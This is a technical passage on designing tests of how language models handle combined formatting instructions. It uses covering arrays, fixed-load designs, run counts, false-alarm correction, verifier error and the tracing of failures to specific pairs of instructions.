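Models agree to some extent about which pairs of instructions interfere most. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* ranks all its pairs by how badly they interact in each of three models. The correlations between the rankings are 0.23, 0.27 and 0.28, which the paper presents as evidence of a reproducible pattern. However, if the rankings include the 15 conflicting pairs, those alone would produce a correlation of about 0.18, because they rank last in every model. That would leave little agreement about the pairs that models could have satisfied. The correlation between advice and maths tasks was higher, at 0.44.

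Results for the other three suspect pairs in the stacking experiment also varied by model. "No commas" with bullets did 17.5 points worse than random pairs in o4-mini and 6.7 points worse in Llama, but 21.7 points better in DeepSeek. A postscript with quotation marks around the whole response did better than random pairs in all three models, though the two had been classed as incompatible when the experiment was designed. Capital letters with required keywords did about the same as random pairs in o4-mini and Llama, and 16.7 points better in DeepSeek.

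Some differences between models may come from a single constraint. Llama 3.3 70B followed MOSAIC's instruction to put the body into a dashed list in 99% of its responses, while DeepSeek-R1 8B did so in 7%. Any pair that includes this instruction will therefore have a low pass rate in DeepSeek, whatever the other instruction is. Training may also matter, since Jadhav and colleagues found a consistent interaction in both the smaller and larger GPT-4o models but in neither GPT-4.1 model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions better.

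Newer models have replaced nearly all the models tested in these experiments. A company can use a published list of bad pairs to decide what to include in a test, such as JSON, length limits and exact counts, but not to determine which pairs will fail in the model it uses now.

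## How is a covering array built for a set of instructions?

A tester has to build a test for each model to find out which pairs fail in it. The procedure, which comes from software testing, is to list the constraints, choose the values each can take, mark the conflicts, choose a strength, generate the array and check what it covers. Kampel (2024), in *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*, applies it to the consistency of language models. For instructions, however, the shortest array is often a poor choice because it puts too many constraints into each prompt.

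### Parameters and values

Most constraints can start as on/off parameters. A constraint that contains a number can have more values, such as absent, loose and strict. For the word limit, these might be no limit, at most 300 words and at most 150 words.

A tester can use the model's unconstrained responses to choose the values. If the model usually writes 200 words to a landlord about the heating, a limit of 300 changes nothing, but a limit of 150 makes it write less. For a program that admits employees between 9 am and 5 pm, Kuhn and colleagues test 9 am, 5 pm and the minutes just before and after each, because programmers make more mistakes at boundaries. A language model has no such sharp boundary, but a tester can still pick one value that the model would meet anyway and one that it wouldn't.

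The topic can also be a parameter, as can the wording of an instruction ("do not use commas" or "avoid commas"). More values can require more prompts, because a pairwise array needs at least one prompt for each combination of values from the two parameters with the most values. If the topic has ten values and the word limit has three, the array needs at least 30 prompts. The 2010 guide recommends at most eight to ten values per parameter. A tester with more topics than that can assign them to prompts at random, but then some constraints may never appear with some topics.

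Choosing constraints that each control only one feature of the response also helps. Vasileva considered a rule that sentence lengths must follow the Fibonacci sequence, which would have fixed the number of sentences, their lengths and their order. The rule conflicted with so many other constraints that a looser version replaced it.

### Choosing the strength

The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n, for n parameters with v values each and strength t. Adding parameters therefore costs little, while raising the strength costs a lot. For a panel of 34 on/off switches, Kuhn and colleagues need 33 tests to cover every triple and 85 to cover every set of four. Their smartphone example has nine settings with three to five values each, which makes 172,800 configurations:

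| Strength | Tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 137 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 5 | 2,532 |
| 6 | 9,168 |

The guide suggests starting with pairs and raising the strength until the tests find no new failures, but the browser tests described above showed that this can stop too early. For instructions, I would test all pairs first, then triples only among the constraints that caused trouble in the studies described above.

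### How the greedy method works

Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, describe a widely used way to generate covering arrays. The method adds one parameter at a time, which is why its name stands for "in-parameter-order-general". For strength t, it works as follows:

1. Write down every combination of the first t parameters.
2. Add the next parameter as a new column. In each existing row, choose the value that covers the most combinations still missing. Lei and colleagues call this horizontal growth.
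3. Add rows for the combinations that are still missing, leaving blank any value that doesn't matter yet. Fill in these blanks where possible before adding another row. This is vertical growth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every parameter has a column.

Take "no commas" and bullets, each on or off, and a word limit that can be off, loose or strict. For pairs, the first step gives the four combinations of "no commas" and bullets. Horizontal growth then adds a word limit to each:

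| Prompt | No commas | Bullets | Word limit | Added by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | horizontal growth |
| 2 | off | on | loose | horizontal growth |
| 3 | on | off | strict | horizontal growth |
| 4 | on | on | off | horizontal growth |
| 5 | on | off | loose | vertical growth |
| 6 | off | on | strict | vertical growth |

Prompt 4 sets the word limit to "off" because that covers two new pairs, while "loose" or "strict" would cover only one. Four pairs are still missing. Prompt 5 starts as "no commas on, bullets blank, limit loose". The next missing pair is "bullets off, limit loose", so the blank becomes "off". Prompt 6 covers the last two pairs in the same way. NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* has the same example with abstract parameters. Six prompts is the minimum because bullets and the word limit alone have six combinations.

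The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without looking ahead, so it doesn't always find the shortest array. Lei and colleagues' example uses 14 tests to cover all triples for three on/off parameters and one with three values, but 12 are enough. (For each of the three values, use either the four rows with an even number of "on" settings or the four with an odd number, and use each set at least once.) Most of the waste comes at the end. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SeqTG*, ran two greedy tools on 100 random configurations and found that the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015), in *Improving IPOG’s Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, shortened the arrays for many real systems by improving the order in which vertical growth handles the missing combinations.

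A few extra rows matter less for a language model than for software that people must test by hand. They repeat some pairs alongside different instructions, which is useful when the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time.

Testers rarely need to write the algorithm. NIST's free tool ACTS uses IPOG and reads a text file of parameters, values and forbidden combinations. Microsoft offers a similar tool called PICT. According to a copy of its manual at Nantes Université, PICT covers pairs unless the user asks for a higher strength, and can start from a file of tests the user wants to include.

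### Ten constraints in six prompts

For on/off parameters, a tester can build the shortest pairwise array by hand. In the writing assistant's array, prompt 1 has every constraint off. Each constraint is on in a different set of three of the other five prompts. There are ten such sets, one for each constraint.

| Constraint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three paragraphs | off | on | on | on | off | off |
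| word limit | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| no commas | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| keyword | off | on | off | on | on | off |
| banned word | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| title | off | on | off | off | on | on |
| bullets | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| lowercase | off | off | on | on | off | on |
| closing phrase | off | off | on | off | on | on |
| no digits | off | off | off | on | on | on |

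To prove that this covers all 180 pair-value combinations, take any two constraints, A and B:

- Both are off in prompt 1.
- Both are on in at least one prompt. Each is on in three of prompts 2 to 6, and two groups of three can't fit into five prompts without overlapping.
- A is on and B is off in at least one prompt. Their groups have the same size but aren't identical, so A's group contains a prompt that B's doesn't.
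- B is on and A is off in at least one prompt, for the same reason.

No array can do this in five rows. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest number of on/off parameters that N rows can handle as C(N − 1, N/2), with N/2 rounded up. That is four parameters for five rows, ten for six, 15 for seven, 35 for eight and 56 for nine.

Prompt 1 contains no constraints, so a tester can run all ten verifiers on the responses to it and see which constraints the model meets without being asked. If the model almost never writes "very" anyway, a high pass rate on the constraint banning that word is weak evidence that the model follows instructions.

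The other five prompts have a load of six, so every pair in them appears with four other constraints. Prompt 3 is the only one that combines "no commas" with bullets, and it also asks for three paragraphs, a word limit, lowercase and the closing phrase. If the model uses commas there, the cause may be bullets, any of the other four constraints, or the load itself.

Serra and colleagues point out that swapping on and off throughout a column preserves coverage. Swapping every column gives five prompts with a load of four and one with a load of ten. This is better for 30 of the pairs, which appear together in a prompt with a load of four, but the other 15 appear together only in the prompt with all ten constraints.

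### The problem with 36 constraints

A pairwise array with eight rows can cover at most 35 constraints, so Vasileva's 36 need nine rows. In the same construction, one prompt is empty and each constraint appears in a different set of five of the other eight prompts. Those eight prompts contain an average of 36 × 5/8 = 22.5 constraints each.

Most of these prompts are unusable. Vasileva's program rejected about 98% of random sets of twelve constraints, and larger sets are even more likely to contain conflicts. Swapping on and off lowers the average to 13.5 constraints in eight of the prompts, but the ninth then contains all 36, some of which contradict each other. Even without conflicts, a model given this many constraints would fail so many of them that one bad pair would be hard to notice.

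### Covering pairs at a fixed load

A fixed-load covering design avoids this problem. The tester chooses how many constraints each prompt has, perhaps the number that users typically combine, and finds a set of prompts such that every pair of constraints appears together in at least one prompt.

Each of the 36 constraints must appear at least once with each of the other 35. A prompt holds four constraints, so each prompt that contains a given constraint pairs it with three others. That constraint must therefore be in at least 35/3 prompts, which rounds up to 12. Together, the 36 constraints need at least 36 × 12 = 432 places, which takes at least 108 prompts at four places per prompt.

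To cover every triple with four constraints per prompt, each pair must appear with each of the 34 other constraints. A prompt containing the pair has room for two others, so the pair needs at least 17 prompts. Each constraint belongs to 35 pairs, so it must appear with a partner at least 35 × 17 = 595 times. Each prompt containing the constraint provides three of these appearances, so the constraint needs at least 199 prompts. Since there are 36 constraints and each prompt holds four, the full set needs at least 36 × 199/4 = 1,791 prompts.

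Mathematicians call this the Schönheim bound. With ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up, the two calculations are:

pairs: ⌈36/4 × ⌈35/3⌉⌉ = 108

triples: ⌈36/4 × ⌈35/3 × ⌈34/2⌉⌉⌉ = 1,791

The same formula gives the minimum for other loads, shown here with the share of random sets that Vasileva's program rejected:

| Load | Prompts for all pairs, at least | Prompts for all triples, at least | Random sets rejected |
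|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 1,791 | 32% |
| 6 | 42 | 378 | 61% |
| 8 | 23 | 135 | 82% |
| 12 | 12 | 39 | 98% |

A higher load reduces the number of prompts needed, but makes it harder to find sets without conflicts and to tell why a constraint failed. A load of four seems a reasonable compromise for this pool. A tester who also wants to measure the effect of load can run separate designs at two or three different loads.

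The bound isn't always achievable. For the writing assistant at a load of four, it gives eight prompts, but the true minimum is nine:

| Prompt | Constraints |
|---|---|
| 1 | three paragraphs, word limit, keyword, title |
| 2 | three paragraphs, no commas, bullets, lowercase |
| 3 | three paragraphs, closing phrase, banned word, no digits |
| 4 | word limit, no commas, bullets, closing phrase |
| 5 | word limit, lowercase, banned word, no digits |
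| 6 | keyword, no commas, lowercase, closing phrase |
| 7 | keyword, bullets, banned word, no digits |
| 8 | title, no commas, banned word, no digits |
| 9 | title, bullets, lowercase, closing phrase |

All 45 pairs appear together here, at the price of three more prompts than the six-row array.

If some constraints conflict, a ready-made design will contain prompts that no response can satisfy. Vasileva estimates that about 40,000 of the 58,905 possible sets of four constraints are free of conflicts. A short program can repeatedly pick the conflict-free set that contains the most missing pairs until no missing pairs are left. The resulting design will probably have somewhat more than 108 prompts.

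### How often random prompts contain a pair

Many benchmarks choose their combinations at random instead. If each prompt combines k of n constraints, a given pair appears on average in k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of the prompts. With 36 constraints, this is 12/1,260, or 0.95%, for prompts that combine four and 0.16% for prompts that combine two.

In 108 random prompts, each pair therefore appears about once on average, but some pairs appear several times and about 36%, or roughly 224 of the 630, don't appear at all. To have a 95% chance of including every pair, a tester would need about 990 random prompts, and to have the same chance of including every triple, about 21,000. Software tests show a similar gap. For ten parameters with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues cover all triples of values in 151 tests, while random selection needs more than 900.

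Even Vasileva's large benchmark had too little data on 29 of the 630 pairs to calculate phi. Some of these may be pairs that the program always rejects, such as "include numbers with a given total" and "use no digits".

One advantage of random selection is that it gives every constraint many prompts with and without each partner, and mixes the other constraints evenly between the two groups. This does not show whether covering arrays find more failures for the same number of prompts.

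### Adding prompts for comparison

A covering design guarantees that A and B appear together, but detecting a presence effect also requires prompts in which A appears without B. In the nine-prompt design, "banned word" and "no digits" both appear in prompts 3, 5, 7 and 8, and neither appears in any other. If the model often writes "very" in response to those prompts, there is no way to tell from the results whether the ban on digits contributed.

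Larger designs are less likely to have this defect. If a design for 36 constraints has exactly 108 prompts, each constraint appears in 12 of them, once with each of 34 partners and twice with the remaining one. At least ten prompts therefore contain A without B. The weakness is that A and B usually appear together in only one prompt, and the other two constraints in it may be the real cause of a failure.

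A matched prompt solves this. The tester copies a prompt that contains B and replaces B with another constraint, keeping the topic, the other constraints and their order the same. Take prompt 4 of the nine-prompt design:

| Version | Constraints |
|---|---|
| original | word limit, no commas, bullets, closing phrase |
| matched | word limit, no commas, lowercase, closing phrase |

The difference in comma failures between the two versions measures the effect of bullets compared with lowercase. Deleting bullets without replacing them would lower the load to three instructions, so the difference would also include the effect of a lower load. The same two prompts also show how bullets affect the word limit and the closing phrase, so one replacement gives three comparisons.

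Replacing one constraint at a time gives four matched prompts for each original prompt. The writing assistant then needs 9 + 36 = 45 prompts to compare all 90 directed effects (A on B and B on A for each pair), and the larger pool needs 108 + 432 = 540 prompts to compare all 1,260 effects. Each prompt also needs several runs.

One matched prompt can still mislead, because the replacement might be unusually harmful or harmless. The tester should choose replacements at random and use several for each suspicious pair. The tester can also reuse the whole design after shuffling which constraint takes which place. Each shuffled copy covers all the pairs again, with different constraints around them.

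With only ten constraints, it may be simplest to run all 210 possible prompts with a load of four. Each pair appears together in 28 of them, and each constraint appears without a particular partner in 56. The two groups contain every possible selection of other constraints, so the difference in their failure rates is exactly the presence effect defined earlier. With 36 constraints, the same approach would require 58,905 prompts, so larger pools need a design.

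### Keeping conflicts out

If a tester overlooks a contradiction between instructions in a prompt, the model's inability to follow them all can look like an ordinary failure. Wu and colleagues warn of the same problem in software tests with forbidden combinations. The tester therefore has to find conflicting instructions before generating the array.

One way to exclude unusable combinations of instructions is to write rules. Vasileva's program always rejects certain pairs and runs further checks that depend on the numbers in the prompt. For example, one instruction requires the last words of the sentences to begin with the letters of a hidden five-letter word, so the response must have exactly five sentences. This conflicts with an instruction to write three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, which requires at least six. The program also rejects some sets because its verifiers couldn't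 score them properly, such as a request for a JSON object combined with rules about sentences. Recording the reason for each rejection is useful because a better verifier could allow the sets rejected for scoring problems back into the test.

Rules can miss conflicts that no one thought of. A response that passes every verifier is stronger evidence because it proves that the instructions can be satisfied together and that the verifiers can pass a successful response. It also proves this for every smaller selection from the same set, as with the writing assistant's ten constraints.

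However, failing to find such a response proves nothing. A tester who keeps only the prompts that some model has solved, as Xu and colleagues did, may discard the combinations that are hardest for models.

Conflicts can also arise indirectly. Suppose every response from a product must be either a bulleted list or JSON. JSON can't end with a plain closing phrase, and a bulleted list can't be a single paragraph of prose. Instructions to add the closing phrase and to write a single paragraph don't conflict with each other, but together they rule out both formats. Serra and colleagues identify such conflicts before building the array. This problem doesn't arise when every instruction is optional and "off" means leaving it out.

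### What deleting a prompt removes

After finding a conflict, it is tempting to delete the prompts that contain it. But those prompts also cover other pairs. Suppose the bullets instruction changes to "write the whole response as one unbroken list of four bullet points". This conflicts with three paragraphs, and both are on in prompts 3 and 4 of the six-row array. Deleting those two prompts also removes the only tests of eight compatible pairs:

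- three paragraphs with lowercase, the closing phrase or no digits
- bullets with no commas, the banned word or lowercase
- lowercase with the word limit or the keyword

The title constraint would also be on in every remaining prompt except the empty one, so the array would no longer test any other constraint without it. The results would not show that these tests were missing.

A simple repair is to replace each faulty prompt with two copies, one without bullets and one without three paragraphs. Every permitted pair from the original is still in at least one copy, and the array grows from six prompts to eight. Specifying the conflict as a constraint in the generator can sometimes produce a smaller array. In one of Kuhn and colleagues' examples, the array shrank from ten tests to nine when they added a constraint to ACTS that Internet Explorer runs only on Windows.

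Wu and colleagues distinguish hard rules, which describe impossible combinations, from soft rules, which describe combinations a tester sees no need to test. I would use soft rules sparingly for instructions, because people combine instructions in ways product teams don't expect.

Excluding conflicting sets also changes which constraints the test contains. At high loads, constraints that conflict with many others rarely remain, so the test consists mostly of constraints that are easy to combine. This is another reason to prefer low loads and to report how many sets the conflict check rejected.

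Conflicting instructions are still worth testing, because users will sometimes give them. The tester should keep these prompts in a separate set, as Vasileva did, because including them in the main results would add failures that no model could avoid.

### The order of the instructions

A covering array specifies which constraints a prompt contains but not their order. Vasileva cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which reordering constraints changed performance by up to 25%. In Vasileva's own tests, a constraint's position in the list had almost no correlation with its pass rate (0.03 on average, in either direction). The order of two particular constraints could still matter. For example, an instruction to use bullets could cause more comma failures when it comes after "no commas" than before it.

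Software testers use a sequence covering array when the order of events matters. This is a set of orderings in which any t items appear in every possible sequence at least once, though other items may come between them. For pairs, any list and its reverse are always enough, because reversing the list switches the order of every pair. Running every prompt with its instructions in both orders would double the 108-prompt design to 216.

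Covering every sequence of three instructions takes more orders. For ten instructions, Kuhn and colleagues need 14 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, and for a prompt with four, they need six of the 24. Their method is also greedy, in that it generates many candidate orders and keeps the one that contains the most sequences not yet covered.

Reversing a list doesn't separate relative order from position, because the instructions in the middle stay near the middle. For a prompt with four instructions, the tester can start the list at each instruction in turn, moving the earlier ones to the end, and also reverse each of these four lists. Across the eight orders, every instruction appears in every position twice and comes before each of the others in four.

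Some orders may be impossible. Kuhn and colleagues used 19 tests for a system with eight steps, where only about 7,000 of the 40,320 orders were valid and distinct, partly because a scan couldn't run before its application was open. Instructions can have similar dependencies. For example, "Put the title in capitals as well" makes sense only after the prompt has asked for a title.

### Checking coverage before and after the run

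Before the test begins, a program should list every permitted combination and count how many prompts contain it. For the writing assistant's six-row array, this gives 180 counts, all above zero. The check catches errors that are easy to miss by eye, such as those introduced when someone edits a prompt after generating the array.

The tester should count the covered pairs again using only prompts that produced a usable response. In Vasileva's experiment, safety filters blocked 340 of the 4,527 prompts for Claude 4.7 Opus and technical errors removed another 57, almost 9% in total. Losing the same share of a 108-prompt design would leave about 55 pairs untested, because most pairs appear only once. Technical errors may disappear on a second attempt. If a filter keeps blocking a prompt, the tester can apply the same constraints to a different topic and then count again.

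## How many runs does each combination need, and how is the cause of a failure found?

A covering design determines which constraints go into each prompt, but not how many responses to collect. For a repeatable program, one run per row is enough, because a test that includes the faulty combination fails every time. *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software* (Grömping, 2024) states the assumption that the same test gives the same outcome "again and again". A language model, however, can break an instruction in one response and follow it in the next, so a single pass is weak evidence that it follows the combination reliably.

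A tester can set many models to always choose the most probable next word, as Vasileva did, but their answers may still vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) runs each prompt 50 times to measure how much the probabilities themselves vary. Even a repeatable answer about one topic is only one observation of how the constraints work together.

### Seeing a failure is easier than showing an interaction

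Suppose a combination fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and r runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^r. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^r.

At a failure rate of 10%, 28 runs give a chance of 94.8% and 29 runs give 95.3%.

| Failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
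|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

When the failure rate p is low, a combination needs about 3/p runs. The formula also shows that 29 passes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but not that it is zero.

Seeing a failure doesn't show an interaction. If "no commas" fails in 10% of responses whatever its partner, a tester who runs it 29 times with bullets will almost certainly see a failure, and bullets will have had nothing to do with it. To show a presence effect, the tester has to compare two failure rates, p1 without bullets and p2 with them. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

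n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes 7.85 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200 runs per group. Distinguishing 10% from 30% takes about 60 per group, and 10% from 15% about 680.

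Testing whether a third constraint makes the effect worse takes more runs, because the tester has to compare two differences, each between two failure rates. There are then four groups instead of two, and each needs about twice as many runs to detect a change of the same size, so the total is about four times as large.

Testing all 90 directed effects in the writing assistant separately, with 400 responses each, would take 36,000 responses. A shared design needs far fewer because every response counts towards several comparisons. Running all 210 possible four-constraint prompts on seven topics each takes 1,470 responses, and every constraint then appears 196 times with each partner and 392 times without it. With 36 constraints, there are 630 pairs and each four-constraint prompt contains six of them, so getting 200 responses for every pair takes at least 630 × 200/6 = 21,000 responses.

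### New topics or repeated runs?

The formulas assume that the runs are independent, and repeats of one prompt often aren't. Suppose a pair of constraints always fails on one topic in ten and never on the others. Running one prompt 29 times gives a 10% chance of seeing the failure. Testing the pair once on each of 29 topics raises that chance to 95%.

Real results are often nearly this lopsided. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompt styles and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Vasileva's retries showed a similar pattern, often failing on the same prompts again.

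With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is

(variance between problems + average variance within a problem / R) / N.

More repeats shrink only the second term, while more problems shrink both. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

Repeats can also make a result look more precise than it is. When Zhou, Wen and colleagues treated all the runs as independent, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. In their data, five runs of one problem had a median correlation of 0.744. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about four, so 200 responses from 40 problems with five runs each give about as much information as 50 independent responses.

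These figures come from programming tasks with little randomness in the choice of words, and the balance may differ for other writing. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for new uses for plastic bottles and found that differences between repeated runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance. Comparing two versions of a prompt on the same topics also removes some of the variation, because a topic's difficulty affects both versions.

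Wording also matters. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* compares ten repeats of each IFEval prompt with ten variants of it. Some variants reword the prompt, some add another instruction, and some change the task or a number in the constraint. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of the original prompts. If its failures had been random, it would have passed all ten repeats of a prompt only 44% of the time (0.921^10). It passed all ten repeats for 85.6% of prompts, but all ten variants for only 71.0%. The variants exposed failures that the repeats had missed, although some variants may have been harder than the original prompts.

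A tester should use most runs on new topics and wordings. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem at first, to measure how much results vary, then adding more problems. On their benchmark, repeats are worthwhile only when adding a problem takes more resources than generating about 3.5 responses, and adding a topic for the writing assistant takes almost none.

### Covering each pair several times

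The constraints surrounding a pair should vary too. Some covering arrays include every combination at least λ times instead of once, and *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) recommends them for systems whose results vary. Stacking λ copies of an ordinary array also works, but it uses more rows than necessary and repeats each combination with the same surrounding constraints. In one of the paper's examples, with 2,000 parameters, seven values each and strength six, 5,964,087 rows are enough to cover every six-way combination once, and 9,073,425 rows, about 1.5 times as many, are enough to cover each one ten times.

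Small arrays save fewer rows, because each pair has four combinations of settings and covering each combination λ times takes at least 4λ rows. For the writing assistant, 12 rows can cover every combination exactly three times, while three copies of the six-row array would take 18. With four constraints in every prompt, 15 prompts can include every pair of constraints exactly twice, while two copies of the nine-prompt design would take 18.

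### False alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no effect. If no constraints interact, testing 45 pairs will produce about two false alarms, and testing 630 pairs about 32. Testing each pair in both directions doubles the number of false alarms.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a suitable correction for a first screening. The tester calculates each pair's p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the pair had no effect, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. For a chosen error rate q, the tester finds the last p-value no larger than its rank times q/m, and flags its pair and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average at most a share q of the flagged pairs will be false alarms.

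Suppose the five smallest of 45 p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.03, and q is 10%. The first five limits are 0.0022, 0.0044, 0.0067, 0.0089 and 0.0111. The first three values are within their limits and the next two aren't. If no later value is within its limit, the tester flags three pairs. Without the correction, the tester would have flagged all five.

Flagged pairs also tend to look worse than they are, because some were flagged partly through bad luck. Retesting them on new topics gives a fairer estimate.

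### One model for all the results

Instead of comparing pairs one by one, the tester can fit a single logistic regression to all the responses. It describes the log-odds that constraint A fails as a sum:

log-odds(A fails) = difficulty of A + b × load + effect of the topic + a pair term for each other constraint in the prompt.

The pair term for A and bullets measures how much bullets raise or lower the log-odds that A fails. A separate term measures A's effect on bullets, so the model can represent one constraint harming another without the reverse. Estimating the load term requires prompts with different loads. Ten constraints produce 90 pair terms and 36 produce 1,260, many of them estimated from few responses.

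The model therefore shrinks the pair terms towards zero, and shrinks them more when they are based on fewer responses. It treats them as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ estimated from all the pairs together. A raw estimate with standard error s is multiplied by roughly τ²/(τ² + s²). Suppose τ is 0.4 and the raw estimate for bullets is 1.2, which would multiply the odds of a comma failure by 3.3. With few responses and a standard error of 0.8, the factor is 0.16/0.80 = 0.2, and the estimate shrinks to 0.24. With more responses and a standard error of 0.2, the factor is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.96.

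Shrinkage works well when most pairs have small effects. If nearly all pairs have no effect and a few have disastrous ones, assuming a bell curve shrinks the estimates for those few too much. Testers should therefore also check the raw failure rates and follow up any pair that fails almost every time.

### When the verifier causes the interaction

Let f be the share of good responses that a verifier wrongly rejects, and g the share of bad responses that it wrongly accepts. If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate is

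f + p(1 − f − g).

If f and g are the same with and without bullets, the observed presence effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − f − g. Constant errors therefore make a real interaction look smaller but don't create a false one.

Verifier errors that depend on the partner instruction are more dangerous because they can create a false interaction or hide a real one. Suppose the three-paragraph instruction fails in 10% of responses with or without bullets, but the verifier wrongly fails 12% of the correct responses that contain bullets. The observed failure rate with bullets is then 10% + 90% × 12%, or about 21%, and the tester finds an 11-point interaction that doesn't exist. Now suppose bullets raise comma failures from 10% to 25%, but the verifier skips most of the list and misses 60% of the failures in responses with bullets. It then reports 10% both with and without bullets.

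Jadhav and colleagues found that models that put code inside JSON sometimes wrote line breaks in a form that the extraction program misread. Without a correction, pass rates under JSON would have been near zero, which would have looked like severe interference.

Before accepting that an interaction is real, the tester should read some responses from both groups, including passes. The detection formula applies here too. If 29 randomly chosen verdicts are all correct, an error rate of 10% or more is unlikely.

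### From a failing prompt to a suspect pair

The six constraints in prompt 3 of the six-row array form 15 pairs, any of which might explain a failure. Grömping describes a simple way to narrow these down by listing the pairs in the failed tests and crossing out those that also appear in a passed test. In one of her examples, with 56 tests, one possible cause remains if only test 10 fails, and three remain if only test 36 fails.

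If only prompt 3 fails, 12 of its 15 pairs also appear in prompts that passed. The other three pairs are possible causes: three paragraphs with the closing phrase, the word limit with lowercase, and no commas with bullets. If the verifier reports that the comma rule failed, only the last of these pairs contains it. But a setting that is off could also be part of the cause. Prompt 3 is the only prompt with the no-commas rule on and the title off, so perhaps a title helps the model avoid commas.

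Some researchers use a judge model to explain the failures instead. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, assigns 20,726 failures to categories such as "not perceived", "misunderstood" and "deprioritized". The paper warns that these labels are inferences, not causes identified by experiment. The software around the model can also change which constraints the model notices, so it may have a large effect even if few failures are labeled as interference from it. Such labels can suggest what to test next, but confirming a cause requires comparing runs with and without it.

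### Locating and detecting arrays

A larger array can identify the faulty pair without follow-up tests. In a locating array, no two pairs appear in exactly the same set of rows, so if there is exactly one faulty pair, the set of failing rows matches only that pair. In a detecting array, every harmless pair also appears in at least one row without the faulty pair, where it can pass. Both kinds have versions for more than one faulty pair and for larger combinations.

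*Constrained Locating Arrays and Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, 2022) describes two failure cases for a shopping application whose four parameters are price, address, delivery and payment. In the first case, the application fails whenever a $50 order has a domestic address. In the second, it fails for $50 orders with same-day delivery and for $50 orders paid by Mastercard.

| Array | Tests | One faulty pair | Two faulty pairs |
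|---|---|---|---|
| covering | 12 | six suspects, including the faulty pair | ten suspects, including both faulty pairs |
| locating | 17 | identifies the faulty pair | blames one harmless pair |
| detecting | 24 | three suspects, including the faulty pair | three suspects, including both faulty pairs |

The locating array gives the wrong answer in the second case because the same three tests fail as in the first. The detecting array never rules out a faulty pair, but it can't rule out every harmless one. In the first case, for example, it can't rule out $50 orders with same-day delivery, because the application offers same-day delivery only within the country. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) reports that without such rules, the three arrays need 13, 19 and 24 tests.

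Jin assumes that every test outcome is repeatable. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) relaxes this assumption by requiring a "separation", which means that the set of rows containing one candidate cause must differ from the set containing any other by at least a given number of rows. With a separation of three, the true pair is still the best match after one wrong result. This works for a system that occasionally gives a wrong reading, but not when a constraint fails in 40% of responses with the pair and 20% without it. If that pair is in ten rows, about six of them will pass, and about a fifth of the rows without it will fail.

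### Removing and replacing constraints

For a repeatable failure, the tester can remove one constraint at a time. If the failure persists, that constraint wasn't needed to produce it and stays out; otherwise, the constraint goes back in. For prompt 3, five extra tests are enough to check every constraint paired with "no commas".

This procedure is almost useless for a model if each prompt is run only once. Suppose the pair fails 40% of the time. After the tester removes an irrelevant constraint, the next response will pass 60% of the time, which makes the constraint look necessary for the failure. The chance of reaching the right conclusion about all four irrelevant constraints is 0.4^4, or under 3%. The elimination rule has the opposite weakness, because a single chance pass can rule out the pair that causes the failure.

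Dougherty and colleagues consider step-by-step follow-up unsuitable for systems whose results vary. That is right if each step depends on a single result. A tester can still proceed in steps by doing enough runs at each step to compare failure rates, and by replacing constraints instead of removing them, as in the matched prompts described earlier.

If both versions are run on the same topics, their results can be compared with McNemar's test, which Jadhav and colleagues used for their programming problems. The test uses only the topics where one version passes and the other fails. If b topics fail only with the suspect and c fail only without it, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

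### Tracing one failure

In an invented example, a tester of the writing assistant first runs the six-row array once on each of 20 topics, for 120 responses. "No commas" is on in prompts 2, 3 and 6, and fails in four, nine and five of the 20 responses, respectively. The failure rate is 45% in prompt 3 and 22.5% in the other two combined. With samples this small, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the tester has also looked at nine other constraints, so the gap is only a reason to look further.

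The tester reads all 20 responses to prompt 3 and finds no verifier errors. The nine failures contain commas, seven of them inside bullet points, and the 11 passes contain none.

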